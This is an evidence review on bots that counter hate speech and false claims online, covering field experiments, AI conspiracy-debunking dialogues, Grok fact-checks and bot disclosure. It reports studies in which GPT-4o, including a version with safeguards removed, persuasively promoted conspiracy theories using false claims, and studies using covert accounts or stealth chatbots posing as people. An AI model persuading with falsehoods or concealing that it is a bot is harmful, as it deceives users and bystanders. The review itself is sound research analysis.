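The review's search in January 2026 would have missed some later work, but a recent paper may report an older experiment. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial on Reddit from November 2019 to April 2020. Software detected insults and posted one of 35 scripted replies, such as "Hey man, do you need a hug?" The main analysis compared about 2,700 users who received a reply with about 21,000 who did not.

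A week later, the two groups were equally likely to have posted another insult. Among people who had often insulted others, those who received a reply posted fewer insults than similar people in the control group. But among people who had rarely insulted others, the researchers' statistical model implies about 6% more insults after a reply. Hemphill and colleagues conclude there was no clear backlash, though the 6% increase, if real, would be a small one. People, not language models, wrote all of the replies.

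The models in these experiments are now old. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality from Llama 3, but current models write much better than either. A newer model given the same instructions could do better if recipients disliked the stock phrases, but a more fluent explanation might not help if they disliked having a stranger explain what was wrong with their post.

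## What do bot replies do to targets and bystanders?

Bot replies seem to draw more replies from other people, and they may slightly reduce the number of likes a hateful post gets. Nobody has checked whether the extra replies agree with the bot or with the hateful post. There also seems to be no direct evidence on whether a bot's reply makes the people under attack feel supported.

Counterspeakers who write for bystanders are mostly trying to influence norms, meaning people's beliefs about what others do and approve of. Someone who sees a post calling refugees parasites, with a dozen likes and no objections, may conclude that people there talk like that and that nobody minds. An objection shows that somebody does mind, and readers who privately disagree with the post may then feel safer saying so. Their replies become evidence for the next reader. Bystanders can also influence the poster.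 *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* points out that a poster whose message gets fewer likes loses a reward for writing it.

It is less clear how this would work when readers recognize that the replies come from a bot, because the replies then don't show how many people object. Readers can still learn from them what a community expects, especially if the platform runs the bot.

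### Likes and replies under Polish posts

The best field evidence on how other users react comes from an experiment that Podolak and colleagues ran in August and September 2023. Four times a day, their software looked for new tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland and randomly assigned each one to receive a reply or not. An account called "The Inclusive Guardian", whose profile disclosed that it was a bot, posted 753 replies that GPT-4 had written and people had approved. Another 729 hateful tweets served as controls.

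The researchers recorded each tweet's likes and impressions (the number of times X showed it to someone) shortly after the reply and again at the end of the experiment. They defined engagement as

engagement = new likes ÷ new impressions.

A tweet that gained 4 likes and 100 impressions would score 0.04. The researchers measured replies the same way, excluding the bot's own. They analysed original tweets separately from hateful tweets that were replies, and tried minimums of 10 and 100 new impressions.

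| Hateful tweets | New likes per 100 impressions, without and with a bot reply | p-value | Other users' new replies per 1,000 impressions, without and with a bot reply | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 impressions | 3.46 and 2.66 (−23%) | 0.027 | 3.2 and 8.1 (+158%) | 0.001 |
| Original, at least 100 | 3.65 and 3.37 (−8%) | 0.279 | 2.6 and 3.4 (+28%) | 0.123 |
| Replies, at least 10 | 3.31 and 3.62 (+8%) | 0.775 | 2.8 and 13.4 (+387%) | below 0.001 |
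| Replies, at least 100 | 3.79 and 3.19 (−16%) | 0.148 | 2.2 and 3.0 (+40%) | 0.140 |

The statistical evidence for the paper's headline result, a 23% fall in engagement, is weak. It is the only significant result among four comparisons of likes, and multiplying its p-value by four to correct for the number of comparisons gives 0.11. The researchers also seem to have tested only for a fall in likes. The more usual two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.054 even before that correction. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.003, but this overstates the certainty because the method treats the average for the answered tweets as exact.

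The fall is also small in absolute terms. The first row of the table includes the tweets in the second row, so most of the 23% fall must come from tweets that gained between 10 and 99 impressions. A typical tweet in the first row gained about 80 impressions, and for such a tweet the fall amounts to less than one like. A quarter of the tweets in the first row gained 27 impressions or fewer. A single like on one of those gives a rate of at least 3.7 likes per 100 impressions, which is above the control group's average, so a few stray likes could have changed the result.

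Random assignment doesn't fully protect the comparison from bias either. The researchers counted impressions after the bot had replied, so the reply could have affected which tweets met the minimum impression count. They also dropped tweets from the answered group when the bot's draft was poor, but couldn't filter the control group the same way because it had no drafts.

### Dissent or provocation?

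The rise in other users' replies is more convincing. For original tweets with at least 10 new impressions, it remains significant after correction for four comparisons. For tweets with 80 new impressions, it amounts to about two extra replies for every five tweets the bot answered.

Podolak and colleagues suggest that this could be social proof, the tendency to do something once other people have done it. In that case, the bot broke an uncomfortable silence and others joined in. But they also suspect that many of the extra replies came from the poster or from people already following the discussion, because the tweets were not seen more widely. They did not analyse the content of the replies.

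Evidence from Gennaro and colleagues gives some reason to expect hostility. Posters who replied to their counterspeech repeated the prejudice or attacked the account far more often than they apologized. If the Polish posters reacted the same way, part of the rise was backlash. This evidence covers only posters, so it doesn't show how bystanders responded.

The fall in likes doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Someone who agrees with a hateful tweet might normally just like it, but after seeing a bot criticize it, might write a defence of it instead. Likes would then fall and replies would rise.

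Bot replies that linked to a source were followed by a 24% larger rise in other users' replies than those without a link, but the links made no difference to likes. Perhaps people argued with the source. Podolak and colleagues also note that the bot may have used more links on subjects such as financial aid, which start arguments with or without a link.

Even a heated argument could do some good if it shows passing readers that the claim is disputed. But for a refugee reading the thread, it only adds two more hostile replies.

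### Which replies make bystanders speak up?

In *Echoes of Norms*, a team based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai asked 52 bystanders directly about bot replies to hate speech. The participants were aged 18 to 27 and mostly undergraduates. The researchers chose people who were active online and opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Each participant read eight hateful posts, on topics the participant had picked, on a mock version of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each post was followed by a reply from "Civilbot", an account labelled as the platform's own. GPT-5 had written the replies in advance.

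The replies followed eight strategies, which combined three choices:

- a question or a statement
- a friendly tone or a sharp one
- an appeal to reason, such as a fact or a rebuttal, or an appeal to emotion, such as condemnation or solidarity.

Every participant saw all eight strategies and rated the replies on five-point scales. Before and after each reply, they also rated their confidence in countering hate and their willingness to join the discussion.

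Participants found Civilbot moderately credible (3.33 out of 5) but rated the strength of its reasons lower (2.84). Appeals to reason did clearly better than appeals to emotion on both quality and acceptance, particularly in a friendly tone. But none of the three choices significantly affected whether people felt able or willing to speak up, so a reply that bystanders rate highly may not get them to join in. The researchers write that a positive tone made people feel more able and more willing to speak up, but their own test does not support this (p = 0.198).

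On average, confidence and willingness rose slightly after the replies. This is weak evidence that the bot helped, because the study had no condition in which people saw the hateful post without a reply. Participants might have become more willing because they had more time to think or guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

The interviews suggest why the average effect might be small. A good bot reply encouraged some participants to reply themselves. One, who had read a post calling Koreans stingy and arrogant, said that Civilbot's warning against generalizing had brought to mind examples to use in a reply. Others feared conflict and preferred to "like" a good bot reply instead of writing their own. A like is a small gain when it comes from someone who would never have replied, but a loss when that person might have.

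People also reacted differently to bad replies. One participant felt less able to respond, reasoning that the AI knew more about the subject and had still done poorly. Another couldn't resist correcting a reply that had missed the point. The researchers attribute the difference to how confident people already were. If they are right, improving the bot would not reliably get more people to join the discussion, because a better reply also gives them a better excuse to stay out.

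Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling Hate Speech Online*, included a group that saw no counterspeech, but the replies in the other groups came from an ordinary user, not a bot. In July 2022, they showed 246 adults in the UK a Twitter thread in which one user made a racist remark about Chinese people to another. Four of the five groups each saw a different kind of reply from a third user, who tried to educate the poster, called on others to step in, changed the subject or insulted the poster. Participants rated how likely they were to do eight things, including reporting the remark, arguing with the poster, comforting the target and ignoring the whole exchange.

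Only changing the subject had a significant effect. People who saw that reply were more inclined to ignore the exchange, at 4.16 on a five-point scale compared with 3.62 for people who saw no reply (p = 0.007). Jia and Schumann suggest that the change of subject may have signalled that the incident wasn't serious. This is a reason to be cautious about bots that try to defuse hate with an unrelated joke or picture.

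The other three kinds of reply made no detectable difference, but with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only medium to large effects. One reply from a stranger is unlikely to have an effect that large. Participants also knew they would not have to follow through on what they said they would do. Jia and Schumann note that studies of real discussions find that counterspeech is followed by more counterspeech. Those studies have much larger samples, but most don't assign replies at random.

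### Does answering a post spread it?

Many platforms rank posts partly by how much reaction they get, and a ranking system may count an objection as interest. A reply could then spread a hateful post to people who would not otherwise have seen it, harming both bystanders and targets. Gennaro and colleagues avoided using neutral replies as a comparison in their experiment because of this possibility. Obermaier and colleagues raise a similar concern about publicly flagging hate speech.

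The objection also affects how to interpret the Polish results. Because engagement is likes divided by impressions, it can fall when a post spreads. For example, a hateful tweet might get 10 likes from 200 impressions without a bot's reply, and 12 likes from 400 impressions with one. The reply would lower engagement from 5% to 3%, even though more people liked the tweet and twice as many may have seen it.

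The impression data show no sign that this happened. Among original tweets with at least 10 new impressions, the median answered tweet gained 78 and the median control gained 87.5. The top quarter of answered tweets gained at least 606 impressions, compared with 1,701 for the controls. Median likes were also lower, at 1 against 3. The tweet with the most new impressions was one the bot had answered, with 240,651 against 173,173 for the top control, but a single viral tweet is weak evidence.

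These figures are reassuring but not conclusive. If the bot raised some obscure tweets from, say, 5 new impressions to 15, those tweets would enter the comparison only in the answered group and lower its median, so amplification of the least-seen tweets could look like a loss of reach. The gap between 606 and 1,701 is also suspiciously large, since a single reply is unlikely to have cut a tweet's reach by almost two-thirds. The control group may have contained more popular tweets by chance, which would make the comparison of likes less trustworthy as well.

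The bot also had no followers, so it was unlikely to spread anything. A well-known account might have a different effect, and Podolak and colleagues warn that it could attract trolls who deliberately promote the posts it answers. The result also might not hold on a platform with a different ranking system.

Replying only to posts that are already popular can limit the risk, but these may be the posts where a reply achieves least. Several participants in *Echoes of Norms* favoured this approach because they thought obscure hate does little damage. However, the Polish bot had no clear effect on likes for tweets with at least 100 new impressions.

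### Do targets feel supported by a bot?

There is some evidence that human counterspeech helps targets. Targets tend to interpret bystanders' silence as agreement with the attack, according to *Too civil to care?*, an experiment on how bystanders judge different kinds of hate speech. In *‘You Got My Back?’*, Van Houtven, Acquah and Obermaier studied how hate speech and counterspeech affect what minority members think of the majority. They ran two experiments with members of the groups under attack, one on homophobic speech (225 participants) and one on racist speech (194). Obermaier and colleagues cite this work, among other research, as evidence that counterspeech can reduce the harm to targets.

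This may apply less to bots. If silence hurts because it seems to show what other people think, an automated reply leaves most of the hurt in place, since those people are still silent. Who replies may also matter. In research on Muslim social media users, Obermaier distinguished between replies from other Muslims and from non-Muslims. A reply from a fellow Muslim can express shared experience, and one from a non-Muslim can show that not everyone in the majority agrees with the attack. A bot belongs to neither group, so it can't itself offer either kind of reassurance.

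The closest evidence on bots comes from the bystanders in *Echoes of Norms*. Some found Civilbot's expressions of solidarity hollow or even absurd. One said, "If a real person says it, I believe they mean it." But another found it reassuring to see Civilbot in a comment section full of racist remarks, as a reminder that normal human values still existed. Targets might have either reaction, or both. Obermaier and colleagues would leave expressions of solidarity to people, and cite research in which people rated AI-generated messages as less empathic than human ones.

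A reply that works well on the poster may be a poor one for the target. Some counterspeech starts by acknowledging the poster's anger, and Obermaier and colleagues warn that targets may see a reply as shallow sympathy for the perpetrator. A refugee who sees a bot tell an abusive stranger that it understands their frustration could reasonably feel worse. The Polish experiment would not have detected this, because the researchers tracked likes, impressions and replies and did not survey refugees.

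Some targets need help that a public reply can't give. Charities told Dinkar and colleagues that in smaller communities and ethnic minority groups, people who abuse women online often know them personally. These abusers try to cut the woman off from her community by spreading lies or private information about her. What her relatives and neighbours think then matters most, and a bot's public reply may draw their attention to what she doesn't want them to see.

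## Can bots correct false claims?

Bots can correct false claims in conversation. In several experiments, people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model became noticeably less sure of it, and much of the change lasted for weeks. The evidence for short public replies to strangers is much less encouraging. In the main field test, Twitter users who received a link to a fact-check then shared slightly worse material than they otherwise would have.

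A bot can answer a false claim with facts. It can cite ticket inspections when someone writes that foreign students never pay on the bus, but those inspections are irrelevant when someone writes that foreign students are scum. Success is also easier to measure with false claims, because researchers can ask people how likely they think a claim is to be true before and after the correction. Belief is closer to what the bot is trying to change than a toxicity score is. But a person may stop believing a claim and still repeat it, or still feel the contempt that came with it.

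### Eight minutes with a chatbot

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American survey participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory, and each participant rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss either the theory or an unrelated subject with the model, and told everyone they were talking to an AI. The model was given each participant's reasons in advance and instructed to argue against them. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

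In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Those who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief in both experiments. In the first, 27.4% of them ended with a rating below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most of them therefore still held the theory, but with less confidence.

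The researchers contacted the first group again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. Even if everyone who didn't respond had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning about the paper. As Phelan summarizes it in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, which cover 2,044 believers with complete ratings instead of the 2,190 first reported. The main conclusions stand, including the reduction of about 20% and its persistence, but the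 more precise figures above come from the original version and may have changed a little.

Independent replications are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. Most of the other dialogue studies share authors with the original study.

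### Beliefs about Jews and feelings about them

One of those studies, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, January 2025), bears directly on hate speech. It tested 1,224 Americans who thought at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory was probably true. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that fights antisemitism, supported the research. Some participants discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a control group talked to it about working from home. A third group also talked to it about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

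Arguing with Claude lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the irrelevant chat, and by 9.3 points more than the warning. The warning therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the irrelevant chat. Many scripted replies, like the warning, say that a belief is harmful without explaining why it is false.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. The researchers estimate that roughly half of the immediate change remained. The debunking group's average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 and then regained less than half of that drop, rising to 70.3. But belief in the control group had also drifted down in the meantime, so the dialogue accounts for only part of the lasting fall.

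The dialogues had no significant effect on how favourably participants overall rated Jews. Most had initially rated Jews at 50 or above on a 100-point scale, even though they believed a slander about them. Among the 266 who began below 50, ratings rose 7.3 points more than in the control group. In a direct comparison at the follow-up, the groups no longer differed significantly, though with so few people a real difference could easily have been missed. Correcting a falsehood may therefore reduce hostility in the people who feel it most, but there is little evidence yet that this lasts.

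### Do the facts do the work?

*Just the facts*, by the same three researchers as the 2024 paper, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants to find out why the dialogues work. The effect survived most of the changes. Rabb and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, summarize the finding as showing that the dialogues work mainly because of the factual content of the model's answers. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports that the effect also persists when people think they are talking to a human expert.

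*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. In two experiments, 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election either discussed those claims with an AI or were in a comparison group. Some dialogues tailored information to the person's claim, and others appealed to the person's values. Both kinds reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly from each other.

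Models can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, so truth may not have a natural advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories about as readily and as effectively, and 22.8% of the checkable claims it made while doing so were false. People seem to be persuaded by a large number of relevant claims presented as facts, whether or not the claims are true.

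Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and its debunking stayed about as effective. Some of the remaining rise presumably came from accurate facts presented misleadingly. In the same series of experiments, a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. When the researchers later told misled participants what had happened and had an AI rebut the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. So a model can undo this kind of damage if someone knows who was misled.

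Old conspiracy theories are also relatively easy to debunk, because a model's training data includes decades of answers to them. Theories about last week's news are harder. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have shown that chatbots can counter theories that are still emerging. A bot might do the most good at this stage, since fewer people have had time to become attached to the theory.

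### A fact-check from a stranger

Before any of these studies, *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) tested corrections on Twitter. The researchers identified 2,000 users who had shared false political news and replied publicly to the false tweets. According to MIT News, the replies came from bots that looked like real people, each at least three months old and with at least 1,000 followers. The replies said something like "I'm uncertain about this article — it might not be true" and linked to the fact-checking site Snopes.

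The bots sent about 114 replies a day between January 30 and February 12, 2020. According to a summary of the procedure on the study site 1Cademy, they sent 1,586 replies before Twitter suspended the accounts, and 1,454 arrived. The replies came an average of about 81 days after the tweets they corrected.

The study measured what else corrected users shared, not whether they still believed the false story. Over the 24 hours after a correction, the quality of the news sources they retweeted fell by roughly 1%, and their retweets became slightly more partisan and about 3% more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

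This is a small backfire. Mosleh and colleagues had considered that a correction could make people defensive, or could shift their attention from accuracy to social concerns, such as who is on their side. The difference between retweets and original tweets fits the second explanation fairly well. Retweeting takes one click, so a passing change in attention might affect it more than writing. However, they did not measure attention, and an irritated person might also retweet more carelessly for a day.

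### Why might the results differ?

The two kinds of experiment differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Dialogue experiments | Twitter experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People who had agreed to take a survey | Strangers who had agreed to nothing |
| Audience | None | Anyone reading the thread |
| Length | Several turns | One reply |
| Content | Answers to the person's own evidence | A standard message and a link |
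| Apparent sender | Usually an AI, openly | An ordinary Twitter user |
| Time since the person stated the claim | Minutes | About 81 days |
| Outcome | Belief in the claim | Quality and tone of later retweets |

The last row may be enough to reconcile them. A Twitter user could read the Snopes page, accept that the story was false, and still keep retweeting angry partisan material about other subjects. Nobody knows whether participants in the dialogue experiments did something similar when they returned to social media. In the 2026 experiments, debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, but these posts did not go to real followers.

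The antisemitism study helps interpret the rows on length and content. Its participants had agreed to take part and nobody else was watching, yet the bare warning lowered belief by only about 4 points. This suggests that a private setting and a cooperative participant are not enough to produce a large change without an argument. The warning also didn't backfire, so the audience or the lack of consent may explain why the Twitter replies annoyed people, if they did.

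Tailoring alone probably doesn't make a public reply effective, since the tailored replies in the Munich experiment did no better than scripted ones. But most of those replies criticized an attitude instead of giving evidence against a claim, so they are not a fair test of correcting false claims.

Dialogues only work if people agree to take part, which limits what they could achieve on a platform even if they work as well there as in a survey. When Foote and colleagues invited Reddit users to chat with a bot about their removed comments, about 12% agreed. If the same share of people who post a false claim accepted a conversation, and their belief fell by 13 points, the average fall among everyone invited would be about 1.6 points. The people who accepted might also be more open-minded and easier to persuade than those who declined.

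One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would find users who had shared a particular false claim within the past day and randomly divide them into five groups. One group would receive nothing. The other four would receive either a single fact-check link or an offer to discuss the evidence, sent as either a public reply or a private message. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone about the claim in a survey with no visible connection to the correction, and record what they had shared. The analysis would have to keep people who ignored an offer to talk in their assigned group, because counting only those who accepted would make dialogue look more effective than it was. If private links improved the quality of what people shared and public links worsened it, the problem would be the audience. If only dialogue changed beliefs, bots that send a single correction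 would have little promise, even if their messages were well written.

### Bots that people ask

A bot that users summon, such as Grok, avoids part of this problem because someone has asked for the answer. But the person asking is usually not the one who made the claim, so the bot informs someone who doubts the claim and corrects the poster only incidentally.

Few people other than the user who asks see a typical answer from Grok. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025. Grok's median reply had 44 views and no likes, and more than three-quarters of users had summoned it only once. *Asking Grok* classified 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify something. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that fact-checking made up 7.6% of interactions with Grok and Perplexity, but they covered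 a longer period and used a different method.

The accuracy of the answers is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers often disagree about the posts that people ask about. *Fact-check?* cites a test by Renault and colleagues on 188 posts, in which Grok-3's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of the research had found a wider gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. In a more worrying result, also from an early version, the two bots called true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, had labelled misleading.

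Bots are particularly weak at fact-checking fast-moving news. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates disinformation, reported on how Grok handled users' questions about claims from a conflict full of AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled pictures from other wars. A wrong answer in that setting is worse when a bot posts it unprompted than when someone has asked for it.

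Grok's answers also often lack specific evidence, which seems to be what makes the dialogues work. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

Wack and Warren also found that the people asking were often wrong to be suspicious. Among posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. In a sample of these verdicts, Perplexity agreed with more than 80% of those it could check. This is some reassurance, although two AI systems that search the same web may make the same mistakes. A bot that only flags falsehoods would not help people who doubt something true, and might make them more suspicious. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checks and misinformation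 warnings also lowered the credibility of accurate information.

The quality of the verdict therefore matters a great deal for readers. Renault and colleagues found that seeing a fact-check from a language model made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that people believed true headlines less when the model mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. Models have since improved greatly and make fewer such errors, but readers who trust the better models more may be less likely to notice the errors that remain.

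Trust in these bots has also started to follow party lines. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

### Notes written by AI

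Community Notes tries to deal with distrust by requiring agreement. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note only if contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. The note appears on the post itself, so every later reader can see it without searching the replies.

This process is slow and selective. For posts that received notes in Bobek and colleagues' data, the first note typically came 10 hours after the post, and the first one rated helpful came after 21 hours. Grok answered within about three minutes of being asked, and when a helpful note appeared, someone had usually consulted Grok already. Contributors rated only 18.8% of the notes helpful. In Wack and Warren's more recent sample, X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts people questioned. X also doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate, although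 contributors had written 2,981 of them for posts in that sample.

Renault and colleagues observed that contributors submitted fewer notes after Grok arrived on X in March 2025. If people ask Grok instead of writing a note, a private answer with 44 views may be taking the place of a public correction with thousands of views. The timing alone doesn't prove this, and Bobek and colleagues found that posts that drew more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note.

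X now lets AI systems as well as people write Community Notes, but people still decide which notes to display. An abstract reposted by Human Progress describes the first field evaluation of an AI note writer, a three-month test on X. The system handled text, images and video, and searched both the web and X before drafting a note. Because it worked through the ordinary Community Notes system, the researchers could test it on the live platform instead of relying on paid workers' judgments. Community Notes ratings are a demanding test of whether a note seems fair to people with different politics, but they don't measure whether it changes readers' minds.

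Of the systems discussed here, this one comes closest to a bot that posts unsolicited corrections and has a check on its mistakes. It doesn't need the poster's cooperation, and it addresses readers rather than starting an argument. An AI writer could remove most of the wait for a first note, but people would still need time to agree on it. If AI writers produce far more notes than volunteers have time to rate, most of the extra notes will go unseen.

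## Should a bot say that it is a bot?

A bot that corrects a false claim is probably only slightly less persuasive if it says that it is a bot, because readers respond mostly to the evidence. Disclosure may reduce persuasiveness more when a bot appeals to a social norm, because such an appeal persuades readers largely by seeming to come from another member of the forum.

Concealing the bot keeps that weight by misleading the poster, the target and bystanders about who objected. An operator could answer that the disapproval is real because it is the operator's own. That is a fair defence of one account sending one reply, but it gets weaker with every account the operator adds, because readers will mistake one person's disapproval for that of several people.

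### How experimenters made their accounts look ordinary

Munger thought the slur experiment depended on hiding that the accounts were bots, because their appeal to a norm would have less force if people suspected it did not come from a real concerned citizen. The accounts therefore also posted remarks such as "Strawberry season is in full swing, and I'm loving it" and shared news articles, which kept rebukes to less than half of their tweets.

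Of the 242 subjects, 51 were in the control group and received no reply. About 30% of the other 191, or roughly 57 people, wrote back, and three of them accused an account of being a bot. Those who didn't write back may have believed the account, doubted it or not cared.

| Study | How the accounts passed as ordinary users | What recipients learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Munger | Bought followers, small talk, shared news | Nothing |
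| Bilewicz and colleagues | A bought Reddit account with a posting history, a male username, delayed replies, small talk written by staff | No debriefing mentioned |
| Bär and colleagues | Accounts at least three months old, unisex names, small talk | The study's goals and methods, with a chance to withdraw |
| Podolak and colleagues | They did not; the profile disclosed the bot | The profile already said so |

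A human ran Munger's accounts, which displayed a false race and false popularity. Bilewicz and colleagues hid that their Reddit account was automated. They also chose a male username to suit r/MensRights and bought an account with more than 500 karma points, Reddit's measure of how well other users have received an account's contributions. A rule requiring only automated accounts to identify themselves would have applied to the Reddit bot but not to Munger's accounts.

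The Polish bot's disclosure was in its profile, so people could easily miss it when reading a reply. The Polish results therefore don't show how people respond to a clearly labeled reply.

Subjects in the three covert studies were not asked for consent in advance. Munger had approval from New York University's ethics board and argued that a rebuke from a stranger falls within the "normal expectations" of using Twitter. Munger did not debrief the subjects either, because that would have meant giving personal information to people with a record of harassment.

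Bär and colleagues argued that users consent to public replies when they accept the platform's terms of service. That consent covers receiving a reply, but it is a stretch to extend it to taking part in an experiment or being misled about who is replying. Defenders of a notorious Facebook experiment made a similar argument in 2014. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, they said that the experiment, which manipulated the feeds of more than 689,000 users to change how they felt, complied with the company's data policy. Bär and colleagues did at least debrief people afterwards, though some may never have read the message.

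### Does a label make a message less persuasive?

There seems to be no field experiment that sends people who post hateful content the same counterspeech with and without a bot label. The closest evidence comes from studies of political and factual messages. Some measure what people think of the source or the message. Others measure whether people change their minds, which matters more for a bot.

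Labels often lower people's opinion of the source. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Labels affect people's opinion of the message less consistently. In one experiment covered by the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In another, people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when the label attributed them to an AI instead of a person, especially if the person was supposedly an expert.

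Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, directly measured changes in opinion. They showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

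Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label produced 0.11 points more change in support than no label and 1.04 points less than the human label, and neither difference was significant. Given the margins of error, the AI label could have reduced the change by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, or 2.9 points compared with the human label. Participants judged the message about equally accurate whatever the label.

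One reason may be that readers no longer assume that a person wrote unlabelled text. Among participants who received no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. As more people suspect that such messages come from a machine, an operator gains less by not disclosing that a bot wrote them.

However, the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong views, and the messages gave reasons and evidence without scolding anyone. Someone who is publicly rebuked just after posting a slur might use the bot label as an excuse to ignore the rebuke.

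Conversations with an AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories when people know that it is an AI. In *Just the facts*, every participant knew this, and the researchers told 132 of them beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief still fell, and the effect was not substantially weaker than among the 333 people who had the standard conversation. The groups were large enough to reliably detect a halving of the effect, but not a small reduction. In a second experiment, the effect also held when 364 people received a single tailored message instead of a conversation. A single message is closer to what a labelled bot would post, although these people had first described their beliefs to the researchers and read the message in private.

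The dialogues also work when people think the AI is a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as occurring "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". This suggests that people may be less receptive when they think they are talking to a machine, but that good arguments can overcome this.

An operator can also disclose that a bot is a bot but hide its purpose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot used natural openings in conversation to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which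 the chatbot argued openly moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

The openly persuasive conversation changed people's views substantially. The covert chatbot had to stay inconspicuous, which limited how often it could bring up basic income, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw it mention the subject. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of honesty.

Naming the sponsor might reduce a bot's persuasiveness more than admitting that it is a machine. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two treatments lowered ratings of a model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations. Someone who is hostile to refugees may accept a correction from a bot but reject one from a refugee charity's bot.

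The best evidence on appeals to norms is indirect. The bystanders in *Echoes of Norms* generally saw the openly labelled Civilbot as signalling the community's norms. A platform has authority over what happens on its site, so its bot may not need to pose as a peer. But the study had no group that saw the same replies from a person, so it can't show how much the label weakened the appeals.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

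The best-known case of covert persuasion by AI took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted replies written by language models, using accounts that posed as people.

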